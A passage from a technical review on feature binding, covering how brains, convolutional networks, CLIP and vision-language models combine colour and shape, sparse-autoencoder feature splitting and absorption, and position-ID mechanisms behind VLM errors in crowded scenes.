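The human visual system seems to mix colour and form less than these networks do. In *Representation of color, form, and their conjunction*, Taylor and Xu (2022) looked for information about colour, orientation and curvature in brain scans of the areas that process objects. They could read both colour and form from nearly all of these areas, including ones that respond mainly to one or the other, and the two features combined additively. Taylor and Xu contrasted this result with the increasingly conjunctive code in convolutional networks in a talk at a 2026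 symposium, *Reimagining the binding problem(s) for the 21st century*.

The contrast may be smaller than it looks. Each point in a brain scan averages over many neurons, which can hide a conjunctive code. Taylor and Xu's 2021 paper cites recordings from colour-selective neurons in macaques that did show interactions between colour and form.

### What happens in transformers?

Tests on transformers are less direct. In the CLIP encoders that Lepori and colleagues trained to compare two objects, swapping the colour part of an object's tokens worked only in the first few layers, and from layer 5 onwards the success rate was at or below chance. This resembles the decline in convolutional networks, but it could also mean that the encoder had already copied the colour to other tokens.

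*Understanding Transformer-Based Vision Models via Modular Feature Inversion* (2024) recoloured objects in photographs, for example turning a stop sign green, and reconstructed the images from activations at different depths. In DETR, an object detector that combines a convolutional network with a transformer, reconstructions of the differently coloured versions became more alike at deeper layers. A plain ViT kept more of the colour. DETR therefore seems to discard colour rather than mix it with form.

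In VLMs, how an object's properties are represented also depends on the question asked. *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) averaged the image tokens of a single object after asking about either its shape or its colour. The averages were organised more by shape than by colour with both questions, but asking about colour increased their component along the direction for the object's true colour. A measurement made with one question may therefore not hold for another.

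### Does vision need separate features at all?

Visual systems may have nothing to bind if they normally mix features. In *Beyond binding*, an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Scholte and de Haan (2025) argue that the binding problem may be an artefact of assuming that the brain processes colour, shape and motion in separate modules. They cite evidence that neurons and brain areas respond to several features at once. They also cite their study of more than 300 stroke patients, which tested eight visual features and found no consistent link between losing one of them and damage to a particular brain area.

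Scholte and de Haan argue that the brain represents features that occur together in nature, such as the colours and textures of fruit. They attribute illusory conjunctions to experiments that briefly show people arbitrary combinations that break these regularities. They also hold that deep networks have no binding problem because they never separate the features.

The claim about networks fits models that name one object per image better than models that have to describe several. CLIP, for instance, does little better than chance at choosing between captions with swapped attributes. Natural regularities also don't help with Scholte and de Haan's own example of a red car and a blue bicycle, since cars and bicycles come in both colours.

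New combinations of properties are another difficulty. The theorem from Uselis and colleagues implies that a network can transfer to them reliably only if its representation has a part for each property that stays the same across objects. Scholte and de Haan list as an open question how deep networks generalise to novel situations without representing every combination separately. Representing properties separately may also make learning easier. Anne Sereno and Zhixian Han reported in another talk at the 2026 symposium that networks with separate pathways for identity and location were more accurate and trained faster than networks with one pathway, and that the advantage grew with the number of objects.

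In *Feature binding in biological and artificial vision* (2025), Roelfsema and Serre responded to Scholte and de Haan, arguing that perceiving coherent objects generally requires binding across separate feature maps. Scholte and de Haan replied in *Beyond binding* (2026) that brain areas specialise without being separate, so later areas can read many conjunctions directly. But they agreed that the brain needs attention and other extra processing when objects hide one another, when a scene is cluttered, or when the task is to work out whose hand is in view. The two sides still disagree mainly about how often such cases arise, though they are routine for a model that has to answer questions about arbitrary pictures.

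### When colour predicts the object

Features can become mixed because they occur together in the training data. If every banana in the data is yellow and every strawberry is red, nothing in the images shows which part of a banana's vector should stand for yellow and which for banana. A network that only has to name the fruit can treat yellow as part of what makes something a banana.

Taylor and Xu tested whether such correlations explain their result. They used a version of ResNet-50 trained on images with the colours and textures of randomly chosen paintings, so that colour no longer predicted the object. Compared with the standard version, colour and form were just as mixed for silhouettes and slightly more mixed for detailed objects. Natural correlations are therefore not necessary for mixing, but they could still add to it for bananas and other things with a typical colour. An average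 over 50 varied objects would barely show this effect.

Correlations can also make a model look better than it is. Nagarajan and Grauman (2018), in *Attributes as Operators*, describe a case from MIT-States, a collection of photographs with labels such as "sliced apple". Researchers use it to test models on attribute-object pairs that are missing from training. Among these unseen pairs, "young" occurred only in "young iguana", and all the iguanas in the test were young. If a model has to choose only from the unseen pairs, it can label these images correctly by recognizing the iguana alone.

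### When the noun changes the adjective

"Red" covers different colours depending on the noun. Red hair is closer to copper, and red wine can be nearly purple. An image encoder could represent hue in the same way for every object and still give red hair and red wine different vectors, because their colours differ. A direction for "red" computed by averaging captioned photographs would blend these hues. A text encoder has the opposite problem, because it receives the same word for both but has to match images of different colours. This variation in what "red" means can't explain the results of Taylor and Xu, who set the hues directly.

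Misra, Gupta and Hebert proposed a way to handle such shifts in *From red wine to red tomato* (2017). Their network combines a classifier for the attribute and one for the object into a classifier for the pair, so the contribution of "red" can depend on the noun. In Nagarajan and Grauman's comparison on MIT-States, this method labeled 12.5% of images correctly when it chose among unseen pairs only. Multiplying the probabilities from separate attribute and object classifiers got 13.9%. Letting the attribute depend on the noun brought no clear benefit there, although few attributes in MIT-States may shift as much as "red" does.

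Words such as "small" depend on the noun in another way. A small elephant is much bigger than a large mouse, so no fixed size counts as small. But representing this doesn't require an interaction term. Suppose a vector contains an animal's actual size followed by the typical size of its kind. A small elephant might be (9, 10) and a large mouse (3, 2). Typical size minus actual size is 1 for the elephant and −1 for the mouse, so a single direction picks out small animals of every kind. Subtracting 2 from the first number would turn a large elephant, (11, 10), into a small one, and would do the same for the mouse.

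### When the property looks different on each object

No such trick works for "sliced", because slicing changes the appearance of different objects in different ways. Suppose an object's vector has two numbers, the redness of its visible surface and the redness of what lies underneath. A whole apple is (9, 1) and a whole watermelon is (1, 9). Slicing exposes the inside, which swaps the two numbers.

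| | Whole | Sliced | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | (9, 1) | (1, 9) | (−8, 8) |
| Watermelon | (1, 9) | (9, 1) | (8, −8) |

The changes are opposite, so their average is zero and no fixed vector can represent "sliced". But a single matrix that swaps the two numbers gives the sliced version of both fruits. The interaction terms are large, but they follow a rule, so anyone who knows it can predict the sliced version of any new fruit.

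Nagarajan and Grauman built a model on this idea. They argue that there may be no ideal vector for an attribute by itself, because "old" affects a church and a shoe differently, and "fluffy" looks different on a dog and a pillow. They therefore represent each object as a vector o and each attribute as a matrix M, so the vector for a pair is

g(attribute, object) = M_attribute · o

We can also write this as o + (M_attribute − I)o, where I is the matrix that changes nothing. The second term is the shift that the attribute produces, and it depends on the object. This flexibility is expensive. With 300 numbers per object, each attribute needs 90,000 numbers instead of 300. (A similar idea existed in linguistics, where Baroni and Zamparelli proposed in 2010 that nouns are vectors and adjectives are matrices.)

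Training brings the vector for an image closer to its own pair's vector than to those of other pairs. The full version also requires that a classifier be able to recover both the attribute and the object from the pair's vector, and that applying "sliced" and then "ripe" give the same result as the reverse order. The table shows accuracy on images of unseen pairs from MIT-States and from UT-Zappos, a collection of shoes labelled by type and material.

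| Method | MIT-States, unseen pairs as options | MIT-States, all pairs as options | Shoes, unseen pairs as options | Shoes, all pairs as options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13.9% | 2.8% | 49.9% | 4.8% |
| Network that combines word vectors | 14.8% | 5.7% | 37.4% | 9.4% |
| Matrices, basic training | 14.2% | 2.1% | 46.2% | 13.1% |
| Matrices, plus recovering attribute and object | 10.3% | 9.5% | 33.2% | 26.5% |
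| Matrices, full training | 12.0% | 11.4% | 33.2% | 23.4% |

The matrices did best when all pairs were options, the more realistic test. On MIT-States, though, nearly all of their advantage came from requiring that a classifier be able to recover the attribute and the object. Without that requirement, the matrices did slightly worse than separate classifiers. The requirement could also help a model with fixed vectors, so these results are weak evidence that the matrices themselves help.

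One negative result does support the idea that these properties depend on the object. Nagarajan and Grauman also required opposites to cancel, so that applying "ripe" and then "unripe" would return the original object. On MIT-States, this lowered accuracy from 9.5% to 8.8% when all attribute-object pairs were options. They suggest that ripening changes the colour of fruit so vividly that "unripe" may not be its visual inverse.

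### Newer results on unseen pairs

Recent methods start from CLIP and have raised accuracy considerably. Liu, Li and Niu (2026), in *Shift by Analogy for Compositional Zero-Shot Learning*, return to adding and subtracting vectors. For each pair in the training data, they compute the displacement r from CLIP's text vector for the pair to the average of its image vectors. They then estimate the displacement for an unseen pair such as sliced bread by analogy:

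r(sliced, bread) ≈ r(sliced, tomato) − r(fresh, tomato) + r(fresh, bread)

If attributes and objects combine additively, the estimate is exact. Otherwise, writing I for the interaction terms of these displacements, the error is

I(sliced, tomato) − I(fresh, tomato) + I(fresh, bread) − I(sliced, bread)

The error can be large. In the fruit example, adding the apple's change to a whole watermelon gives (−7, 17) instead of the correct (9, 1). Liu and colleagues average over many analogies and train a small network to correct the result. They also make a separate estimate from other states of the same object, such as burnt or frozen bread.

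The next table gives each method's highest accuracy on unseen pairs when its scores can be adjusted to favour them over familiar pairs. C-GQA is a collection of everyday scenes with about ten times as many possible pairs as MIT-States. The long list of options pairs every attribute with every object, except for combinations that a filter rejects as implausible.

| Options | Method | MIT-States | C-GQA | Shoes |
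|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | CLIP | 46.0% | 25.0% | 49.1% |
| Short list | Best earlier method | 53.9% | 39.4% | 76.3% |
| Short list | Shift by Analogy | 55.4% | 42.8% | 77.8% |
| Long list | CLIP | 14.3% | 4.6% | 20.6% |
| Long list | Best earlier method | 21.8% | 11.3% | 63.7% |
| Long list | Shift by Analogy | 20.7% | 11.0% | 61.7% |

The scores for MIT-States understate what the models recognise, because the dataset's labels overlap. Answering "wet basement" for a damp basement counts as an error, as does "whipped potato" for mashed potato.

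The analogies contribute little on MIT-States. They raised the average cosine similarity between a pair's reference vector and its real images from 0.29 to 0.54, but the estimates from the same object reached 0.55 without using any example of the attribute. Much of the gain may therefore come from moving the text vector towards images of the object in general. Removing the analogies lowered the model's overall score only from 24.3 to 24.2, while removing the same-object estimates lowered it to 23.9. Analogies helped more with shoes, where they raised accuracy from 24.2% to 28.6% when the model matched images to reference vectors alone. That makes sense if leather looks much the same on a boot and a sandal, while slicing affects tomatoes and bread differently.

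Recognising an unseen attribute-object pair also doesn't show that a model has represented how the attribute changes the object. *DIFFCZSL* (2026) points out that CLIP may match an image to "sliced bread" using separate evidence for "sliced" and "bread". It also describes CLIP's image vectors as clustering by object, with limited structure shared between clusters.

### Do the studies disagree?

Taylor and Xu found that the way late layers represent colour depends on the object, yet colour vectors from simple drawings can steer a VLM's answers about photographs. The steering changed the image encoder's output, not an early layer, so depth alone doesn't explain the difference. But the two tests have different requirements. Steering succeeds if a vector moves the answer from "red" to "blue", as it would for both the square and the star in the example with three colours. Taylor and Xu's measure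 requires all 12 hues to keep the same pattern of similarities across objects.

The tests also use different parts of the activations. Taylor and Xu combined all of a layer's activations into one list, so an object's whole outline could affect the result. Steering changes each image token separately, and a token from the middle of a red star may contain little information about the star's shape. Colour could therefore have the same direction in most tokens and still interact with form in the full list.

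The studies conflict more directly on the effect of training. Taylor and Xu found that training makes the representation of colour less consistent across objects, and Sun found the same with hue loops. But Uselis and colleagues found higher additive scores in trained encoders than in untrained ones. The conflict may arise because they studied different properties. Colour is already consistent across shapes in the raw pixels, so training can easily disturb it. An animal's identity is harder to read from the pixels, so a network has to learn to represent it consistently against different backgrounds.

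*Compositional Structures in Neural Embedding and Interaction Decompositions* (2024) tracked the size of interaction terms during training and found both effects. In one case, the vectors were roughly additive at the start and training destroyed this structure. In another, the additive structure emerged only with training.

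## Do sparse autoencoders find "red", or "red square"?

A sparse autoencoder can find a feature for "red square" in a network that simply adds a vector for red to a vector for square, so finding such a feature is weak evidence that the network mixes colour with shape.

The tool has two parts. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of numbers f₁, f₂, …, most of which are zero. A decoder then rebuilds the vector as b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant vector and each d is a learned direction of length 1. Each number and its direction make up a latent, which researchers label by looking at the inputs that activate it. In the simplest version, training minimises

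|x − rebuilt x|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term measures reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and λ sets its strength. Other versions limit the number of active latents directly. This objective does not depend on whether a latent stands for one property or several.

### Why a combination can cost less

A sparse autoencoder can learn a latent for each colour and each shape, or one for each combination, such as "red square". Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) illustrate this choice with three colours and three shapes in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*.

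| | Separate latents | Combined latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents in the dictionary | 6 | 9 |
| Active for a red square | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activations | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

The direction for "red square" lies halfway between red and square, so one latent with an activation of √2 reconstructs the vector exactly. Combined latents therefore have a lower sparsity penalty than separate colour and shape latents. The three extra latents they require don't add to the loss, because researchers choose the dictionary size before training. But they do take up space in the dictionary, and larger sets of colours and shapes need many more combined latents than separate ones.

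*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) gave an early demonstration of autoencoders learning combinations of features. The data had two pairs of features; call them red or blue, and square or circle. A tiny network compressed these four features into two dimensions, with red opposite blue and square opposite circle. When both features in an input had the same strength, the autoencoders mostly found the four combinations. Of five autoencoders trained with the same settings, only one found any of the original features.

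When the strengths varied independently, the autoencoders found the combinations even more cleanly, even though a strongly red but faintly square input isn't a multiple of "red square". This is because the combined latents have a lower average penalty. If the strengths a and b are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, separate latents have a penalty of a + b, which averages 1. The combined latents can rebuild the same vector from "red square" and a little "red circle" or "blue square". Their penalty is √2 times the larger strength, which averages 0.94.

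Anders and colleagues then trained the autoencoders on data in which 75% of examples contained a single feature. More of the autoencoders learned the original features, but many still didn't. By the same calculation, the average penalty is 0.63 for separate latents and 0.77 for combinations, so the remaining failures probably come from training that got stuck at a worse solution.

This toy case favours combinations because it has no more combinations than features. Anders and colleagues expect autoencoders to find the separate features when the feature sets are larger and each combination is rare.

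### Latents made of other latents

Leask and colleagues found signs that single latents combine several properties in a real language model, GPT-2 Small. They took an autoencoder with 49,152 latents and trained a second, much smaller autoencoder on the latents' directions. This "meta-SAE" described each direction as a sum of about four parts. The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, split into parts for science, famous people, German things, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

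The parts also resembled the latents of small autoencoders trained directly on GPT-2's activations. Some latents in larger dictionaries therefore combine features that a smaller dictionary represents separately, while others capture features that the smaller one missed.

These parts may not be the units the network uses, because the meta-SAE also has a sparsity constraint, so its parts could themselves be combinations. It also explained only 55% of the variation among the directions. Some of the rest could be interaction terms, which belong to "Einstein" as a whole and to none of its parts, or the meta-SAE may have been too small.

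### Does a "red" latent respond to every red thing?

In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces a broad latent for red with narrower ones, such as crimson and scarlet. This does little harm if researchers can find them all. Absorption is harder to notice because the broad latent remains and can look like a clean feature for red, even though it misses some red objects.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found such a gap in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. One latent responded to most tokens that start with S, but not to "short", which activated a latent for that word instead. The "short" latent's direction contained only a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's did, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Removing that component eliminated most of the "short" latent's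 effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

The cause is again sparsity. When one feature occurs only with another, as "short" does with "starts with S", a single latent can represent both. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only with another, the latent for the broader feature switched off whenever the narrower one was present. Absorption takes no extra latents, unlike representing the nine combinations of colour and shape. Chanin and colleagues found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones.

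Colours offer many opportunities for absorption. If strawberries are nearly always red in the data, the "strawberry" latent can include the direction for red while the "red" latent stays inactive. Switching off the "red" latent to remove red from the model's activations would then leave the activations for strawberries unchanged. This can happen even if the network uses exactly the same direction for red in strawberries and cars.

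### The case for separate features

Combinations have a cost that the example of the red square hides. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, imagine someone who coins the word "sidewalktree" because the two things are always outside the window. To describe a tree elsewhere, that person needs another word that cancels the sidewalk. Peng and colleagues proved that if features combine in every possible way and their strengths vary freely, no exact dictionary can use fewer active latents than the one with separate features. (The theorem also requires that different sparse combinations never produce the same vector, which rules out the toy network with two dimensions.)

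They tested the idea on two models that turn a text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in autoencoders with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger autoencoder, up to 131,072 latents. However, a match required a cosine of only 0.7, so "red" would match "red square" in the example above, where their cosine is 0.71. Matching latents by when they are active is more convincing, because "red" and "red square" would correlate at only 0.5 if all nine combinations of three colours and three shapes were equally common. With a correlation threshold of 0.7, this test still matched 60% of latents in one model and 66% in the other.

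Broad features that weaken as an autoencoder gets larger can also recover as it grows further. In an autoencoder with 512 latents, the latent for the prefix "a" responded to 96% of inputs starting with "ab". With 2,048 latents, this fell to 24% because another latent had combined "a" with "ab". With 131,072 latents, it rose back to 95%. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller autoencoders use as many active latents as the largest, so a major cause seems to be too strict a limit on active latents.

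Another approach changes the training objective. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained a meta-SAE alongside the main autoencoder and penalised latents that the meta-SAE could easily rebuild from shared parts. In GPT-2 Large, this reduced the mean absolute correlation between latents by 7.5%, while reconstruction error rose by 9.3%. A language model's scores for how well descriptions of the latents predicted their activity rose from 0.230 to 0.248. However, the correlation measure is a doubtful guide to whether features are separate. With three colours and three shapes, it would be 0.2 for six latents that each represent one colour or one shape, but only 0.125 for nine latents that each represent a combination.

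### Combinations missing from training

If autoencoders recover separate features, they should also work on new combinations of those features. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues tested this in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), using artificial data with more features than dimensions. For instance, the training data might pair red with square and square with striped, but never red with striped. The task was to detect whether one feature was stronger than 0.5. A probe for red can do well in training by relying partly on square, and then fail on red striped objects.

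The proposed alternative replaces the encoder with a separate search for each input. Given a matrix W whose columns are the dictionary's directions, an algorithm called FISTA looks for the weights h that minimise

½|x − Wh|² + λ(|h₁| + |h₂| + …)

When the researchers supplied the true directions, a classifier using these weights was about 97% accurate on unseen combinations, with 50 to 10,000 features. When the method also had to learn the directions, it was 92% accurate with up to 500 features, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations. With many more features, it was less accurate than the probe. The autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size.

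Running the search with an autoencoder's directions didn't help much, so the main problem was the directions. The search might not solve the problem of combinations, because it has the same kind of penalty as the autoencoder. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, the search averaged 95.8% across eight text-classification tasks, against 94.6% for an autoencoder and 95.6% for a probe. None of those tasks held out combinations, so the failure on new combinations has been shown only on artificial data.

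### A yellow shovel

On the simplest view, adding an adjective to a noun should add active latents without removing any, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested this in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. They added up to five adjectives to each of 200 nouns, in sentences of the form "This is a yellow shovel," and recorded which latents were active at the noun.

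In Gemma 3 270M, adding adjectives to a noun typically made 20% to 60% of the noun's original latents disappear, and the loss grew with each adjective. Models with up to 27 billion parameters showed similar trends. In an artificial test, by contrast, sufficiently wide autoencoders mostly kept each feature's latents when two features occurred together.

Absorption, in which a latent for "yellow shovel" replaces the one for "shovel", could explain some of the loss, but Bolik and colleagues saw much the same pattern in autoencoders designed to reduce absorption. About 60% of the latents lost in the middle layers had been active in an earlier layer, usually at the noun. Most of these were close to their activation threshold at the layer where they disappeared, so a small change in the activations could have switched them off.

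The network also contributes to this instability. A language model updates the vector for "shovel" using the words before it, and some latents may respond to a noun directly after "a", so putting any adjective between the two would affect them. The experiment shows that a list of active latents is unstable, but not how much the network's representation of the shovel has changed.

### Do the effects of single latents add up?

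Even if the decoder adds its latents together, later layers can respond to them in combination. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured this by taking the 16 most active latents for a prompt and removing different subsets of them. They fitted a formula that gives each latent a fixed effect on the model's output, then tested it on new subsets. If g is the output, the interaction between two latents is

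g(both) − g(only the first) − g(only the second) + g(neither)

averaged over the possible subsets of the other latents.

The tests covered three models and six behaviours, such as copying and choosing the right verb form. Fixed effects usually predicted the results well. In all 18 cases they worked better for the autoencoder's latents than for randomly rotated versions of the same 16 contributions, so the autoencoder's directions aren't arbitrary. For verb agreement in Mistral 7B, for example, fixed effects left 2% of the variation unexplained, compared with 12% after rotation. Including interactions between pairs improved the predicted ranking of subsets in every case, raising the average correlation from 0.978 to 0.996.

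Steering was less additive. When Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 steering directions to Llama 3.1 8B, a fixed effect for each direction left 64% of the variation in the model's performance on exam questions unexplained. Including pairwise interactions reduced this to 39% and raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.78. The separate effects of steering with "red" and "square" may therefore poorly predict their combined effect.

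None of the six behaviours required matching properties to objects, and behaviours that do may depend more on interactions between latents. If a model answers "yes" only when the latents for "red" and "square" are both active, the best additive fit, which gives each latent a fixed effect, leaves a third of the variation unexplained. But if the dictionary has a single latent for "red square", an additive fit explains the same behaviour perfectly. A good additive fit therefore doesn't show that the latents stand for separate properties.

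### Reading a list of active latents

If a network sums its objects into one vector with no interaction terms between color and shape, a red square and a blue circle give the same vector as a blue square and a red circle. An autoencoder must then activate the same latents for both scenes. If it has separate latents for color and shape, "red", "blue", "square" and "circle" activate, which doesn't show which color goes with which shape. If it has combined latents, "red square" and "blue circle" may activate for both scenes, which is wrong for one of them and suggests a binding that isn't in the vector.

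The opposite mistake is possible in a network that has interaction terms, such as CLIP's text encoder. An autoencoder with only separate latents for each property could reconstruct most of each caption's vector and leave the binding information in its reconstruction error.

Researchers can test whether the network itself encodes "red square" as a sum of color and shape, without using the autoencoder, by averaging the network's activations separately for red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. If red square − blue square − red circle + blue circle is close to zero, the network's code for these properties is additive, and a "red square" latent is a product of the autoencoder. If the result is large, the network's code is not additive, even if every latent has a label like "red" or "square".

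## How do vision-language models bind features, and why do they mix them up?

A VLM's language model receives a separate token for each image patch. To name the colour of a square, it has to find the patches that show the square and read the colour only from those. *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) found that VLMs locate the right patches using a signal for the object's position in the image, called a position ID. Like a binding ID in text, a position ID encodes nothing about the object's colour or shape.

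In their main task, the image contains several coloured shapes and the prompt describes all but one of them, as in "This image contains a red square, a blue circle and a". The model has to name the missing object. According to Assouel and colleagues, it does this with three sets of attention heads:

1. At the words "red square", ID retrieval heads find the image tokens that match the description and copy the object's position.
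2. At the last token, ID selection heads use the positions of the objects described so far to pick the position of the missing one.
3. Feature retrieval heads then look for image tokens with that position and copy their colour and shape.

Qwen2-VL's activations fit this order. They tracked a described object's position best in layers 14 to 17, at the words for that object. At the last token, they tracked the missing object's position best in layers 18 to 21, and its colour and shape best in layers 23 to 26.

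To find the heads, the researchers used activation patching, which replaces a head's output on one image with its output on another. Suppose the first image has an orange triangle on the left and a purple one on the right, and the prompt mentions the orange one, so the correct answer is "purple". In the second image, the triangles are swapped, so an ID retrieval head's output at the words "orange triangle" contains the position on the right. Copying that output into the first run should make the model treat the purple triangle as already described and answer "orange". Copying an ID selection head's output at the last token should also produce "orange", because that output points to the left, where the purple triangle is in the second image but the orange one is in the first. For feature retrieval heads, the second image instead had a pink triangle in place of the purple one, and the expected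 answer was "pink".

Assouel and colleagues identified three sets of attention heads in seven models from the Qwen and LLaVA families. In Qwen2-VL, the ID retrieval heads were mostly in layers 12 to 16, the ID selection heads in layers 18 and 19, and the feature retrieval heads in layers 20 to 27.

### Changing the position signal

If these heads pass on positions, changing the position should change which object the model describes. The researchers tested this on realistic computer-generated scenes with two coloured animals. They averaged the heads' outputs for the left and right animals, then subtracted one average and added the other. For feature retrieval heads, they changed the queries instead. The model then described the animal on the other side in more than 79% of cases, for all three sets of heads and all seven models. These are best-case figures, because they tried many intervention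 strengths and numbers of heads and reported the most successful combination.

Changing the image tokens also works. An earlier version of the paper, *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025), used images of four objects and asked Qwen2-VL for the colour of a named shape. The researchers calculated the average difference between the keys at two positions, then used it to swap the position signals of two objects. In the layers with feature retrieval heads, this made the model report the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases, but it worked far less well in earlier layers. The 2026 version extended the test to six models and changed the keys before the attention operation applies its positional rotation, so the rotation can't explain the effect.

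The position signal also resembles the order numbers in text. Assouel and colleagues placed groups of four objects in different corners of a larger grid, so that one object stayed at the centre of the image while its place within the group changed. In the Qwen models, the activations mainly followed its place within the group. The difference was smaller in the LLaVA models. In the 2025 experiments, Qwen2-VL always listed four objects in a regular grid in reading order, from top left to bottom right.

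Several tasks seem to share these signals. Position vectors from the description task improved five models' answers to questions such as which colour is directly to the left of a given object. Counting may depend on the same heads. Disabling the 250 of Qwen2.5-VL-32B's 2,560 heads that scored highest in the patching tests reduced its counting accuracy to zero, while disabling the 500 lowest-scoring heads left it near 70%. But the highest-scoring heads may also matter for many other things, so this is weaker evidence than the exchanges of position.

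### Tracing errors to the position signal

Assouel and colleagues compared images in which every object had its own colour and shape with images in which objects shared a few colours and shapes. For example, nine objects might cover every combination of three colours and three shapes. The models were much less accurate when objects shared properties, and their activations tracked position less well, both at the words for the described objects and at the last token.

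To test whether the poor position signal caused the errors, the researchers replaced the outputs of the ID selection heads with their average outputs for the same position in images of distinct objects that the model had described correctly.

| Model | Distinct objects | Shared properties | Shared properties, with replacement | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% | 11% |
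| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% | 29% |

The 2025 version replaced the whole activation vector at Qwen2-VL's last token, which also closed about half the accuracy gap. With nine objects, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, compared with 99% for distinct objects.

These results are causal evidence that some of the errors arise by the time the model selects a position. However, the replacement also supplies the right answer's position, so it could correct an error whatever had gone wrong earlier. In three of the four models in the table, most of the gap remained. The averages may be poor substitutes for a clear signal, or errors may also arise later, when the model reads the colour and shape.

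Lack of information can't explain the errors. When the objects cover every combination of a few colours and shapes, a model could work out the missing object from the list in the prompt, even without the image.

### Where the position signal comes from

Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models*, found that the language model both constructs the position signal itself and receives it from the image encoder, but that the encoder's signal dominates. They studied two Qwen2-VL models, Qwen3-VL-8B, Gemma 3 4B and Pixtral 12B. Most of their images showed three objects in a row or column, and the questions were about the object on one side of another.

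They first copied the last token's activations from a run of Qwen2-VL-7B on another image into its run on the original image. Suppose the correct answer was the colour of the first square in the original image and the colour of the third square in the other. Copying at layers 20 to 22 made the model name the colour of the third square in the original image. Copying from layer 23 onwards made it name the colour of the third square in the other image. So the last token encodes the square's position at earlier layers than its colour, as Assouel and colleagues also found.

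Cui and colleagues then trained probes on the image tokens as they enter the language model. The probes identified almost perfectly which of the three places an object occupied. They also classified background tokens consistently. For example, they classified tokens above and below the left-hand square as "left", so the position signal formed a vertical strip in the image.

To test whether the model uses these strips, the researchers swapped them between two images. Suppose the first image shows red, green and blue squares from left to right, and the second shows them in reverse. The researchers replaced the strip around the red square in the first image with the one around the red square in the second, which carries a position signal for "right". They did the same for the blue square, whose new strip carries a signal for "left". This changed the position signals but left the colours in place.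 When asked what was to the left of the green square, the model now answered "blue". The swap worked at the encoder's output and in the language model's layers up to layer 24. Swapping only the tokens on the squares themselves did not reliably change the answer.

To test what the language model can do alone, Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's position signal. They replaced each square's tokens with those for a square of the same colour in the middle of an otherwise empty image, and replaced the background tokens with those from a blank image. Accuracy dropped substantially but stayed above the one-in-three chance level. Swapping only the squares' tokens now did change the answer, at layers 11 to 20. The language model can therefore build its own position signal on the objects' tokens, as it does with words, but mostly as a backup.

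Differences in method may explain why exchanging only the squares had a weak effect, while Assouel and colleagues succeeded by changing only the patches on each object. Assouel and colleagues changed the keys in several layers, at the point where the feature retrieval heads use them. Cui and colleagues changed one layer at a time and left the old position signal in the background, where later layers could recover it. Cui and colleagues also asked about spatial relations, for which the background may matter more than it does for finding a named shape.

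Strengthening the encoder's signal can correct models' errors about photographs. Cui and colleagues added the probes' directions to all the image tokens and asked whether one object was left of, right of, above or below another. Accuracy rose from 53% to 72% in Gemma 3 4B and from 60% to 82% in Qwen2-VL-2B. This corrected 40% and 54% of the models' errors, while random directions corrected 10% and 13%. The researchers chose how strongly to add the directions for each question individually, but the gains persisted when they chose the strength on separate data.

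Probes for left and right corrected 33% of errors about above and below, nearly as many as the 35% corrected by probes for above and below. Cui and colleagues take this as a sign of a common code for order. But a left-right direction contains no information about which object is higher, so the intervention may help for some less specific reason. The test also covered only where objects are, not which colour belongs to which object.

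### What goes wrong in crowded scenes

In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) gave four VLMs (GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) a version of the visual search task that Treisman and Gelade had used with people. In the easy condition, the model had to detect a green circle among 4 to 50 red ones. In the hard condition, it had to detect a green L among red Ls and green Ts. They measured accuracy because a VLM has no straightforward equivalent of a person's reaction time.

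All the models were perfect in the easy condition with any number of objects. In the hard condition, their accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number rose. Crowding alone therefore doesn't cause the errors. But the hard condition also requires the model to recognise shapes, while the easy one requires only colour. Asking for any L among Ts of the same colour would show how much of the difficulty comes from recognising letters in a crowd.

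Campbell and colleagues found the same sensitivity to shared properties when models described a whole scene. They counted "feature triplets", which are sets of three objects where one pair shares a colour and another pair shares a shape. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes them up may report a yellow X. If no two objects are identical, the number of triplets is

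Σ (number of others with the same colour) × (number of others with the same shape)

where the sum is over all the objects. Nine objects that cover every combination of three colours and three shapes contain 9 × 2 × 2 = 36 triplets, and nine objects with nothing in common contain none. These are the two kinds of image in Assouel and colleagues' error tests.

The models made the most errors on scenes with the most triplets, as did the image generators Stable Diffusion Ultra, DALL-E 3, Parti and Muse. Campbell and colleagues counted the changes needed to turn a model's description into the correct one. This count includes missing objects as well as swapped colours, so it shows that shared properties make scenes harder to describe, but not how many errors were misbindings.

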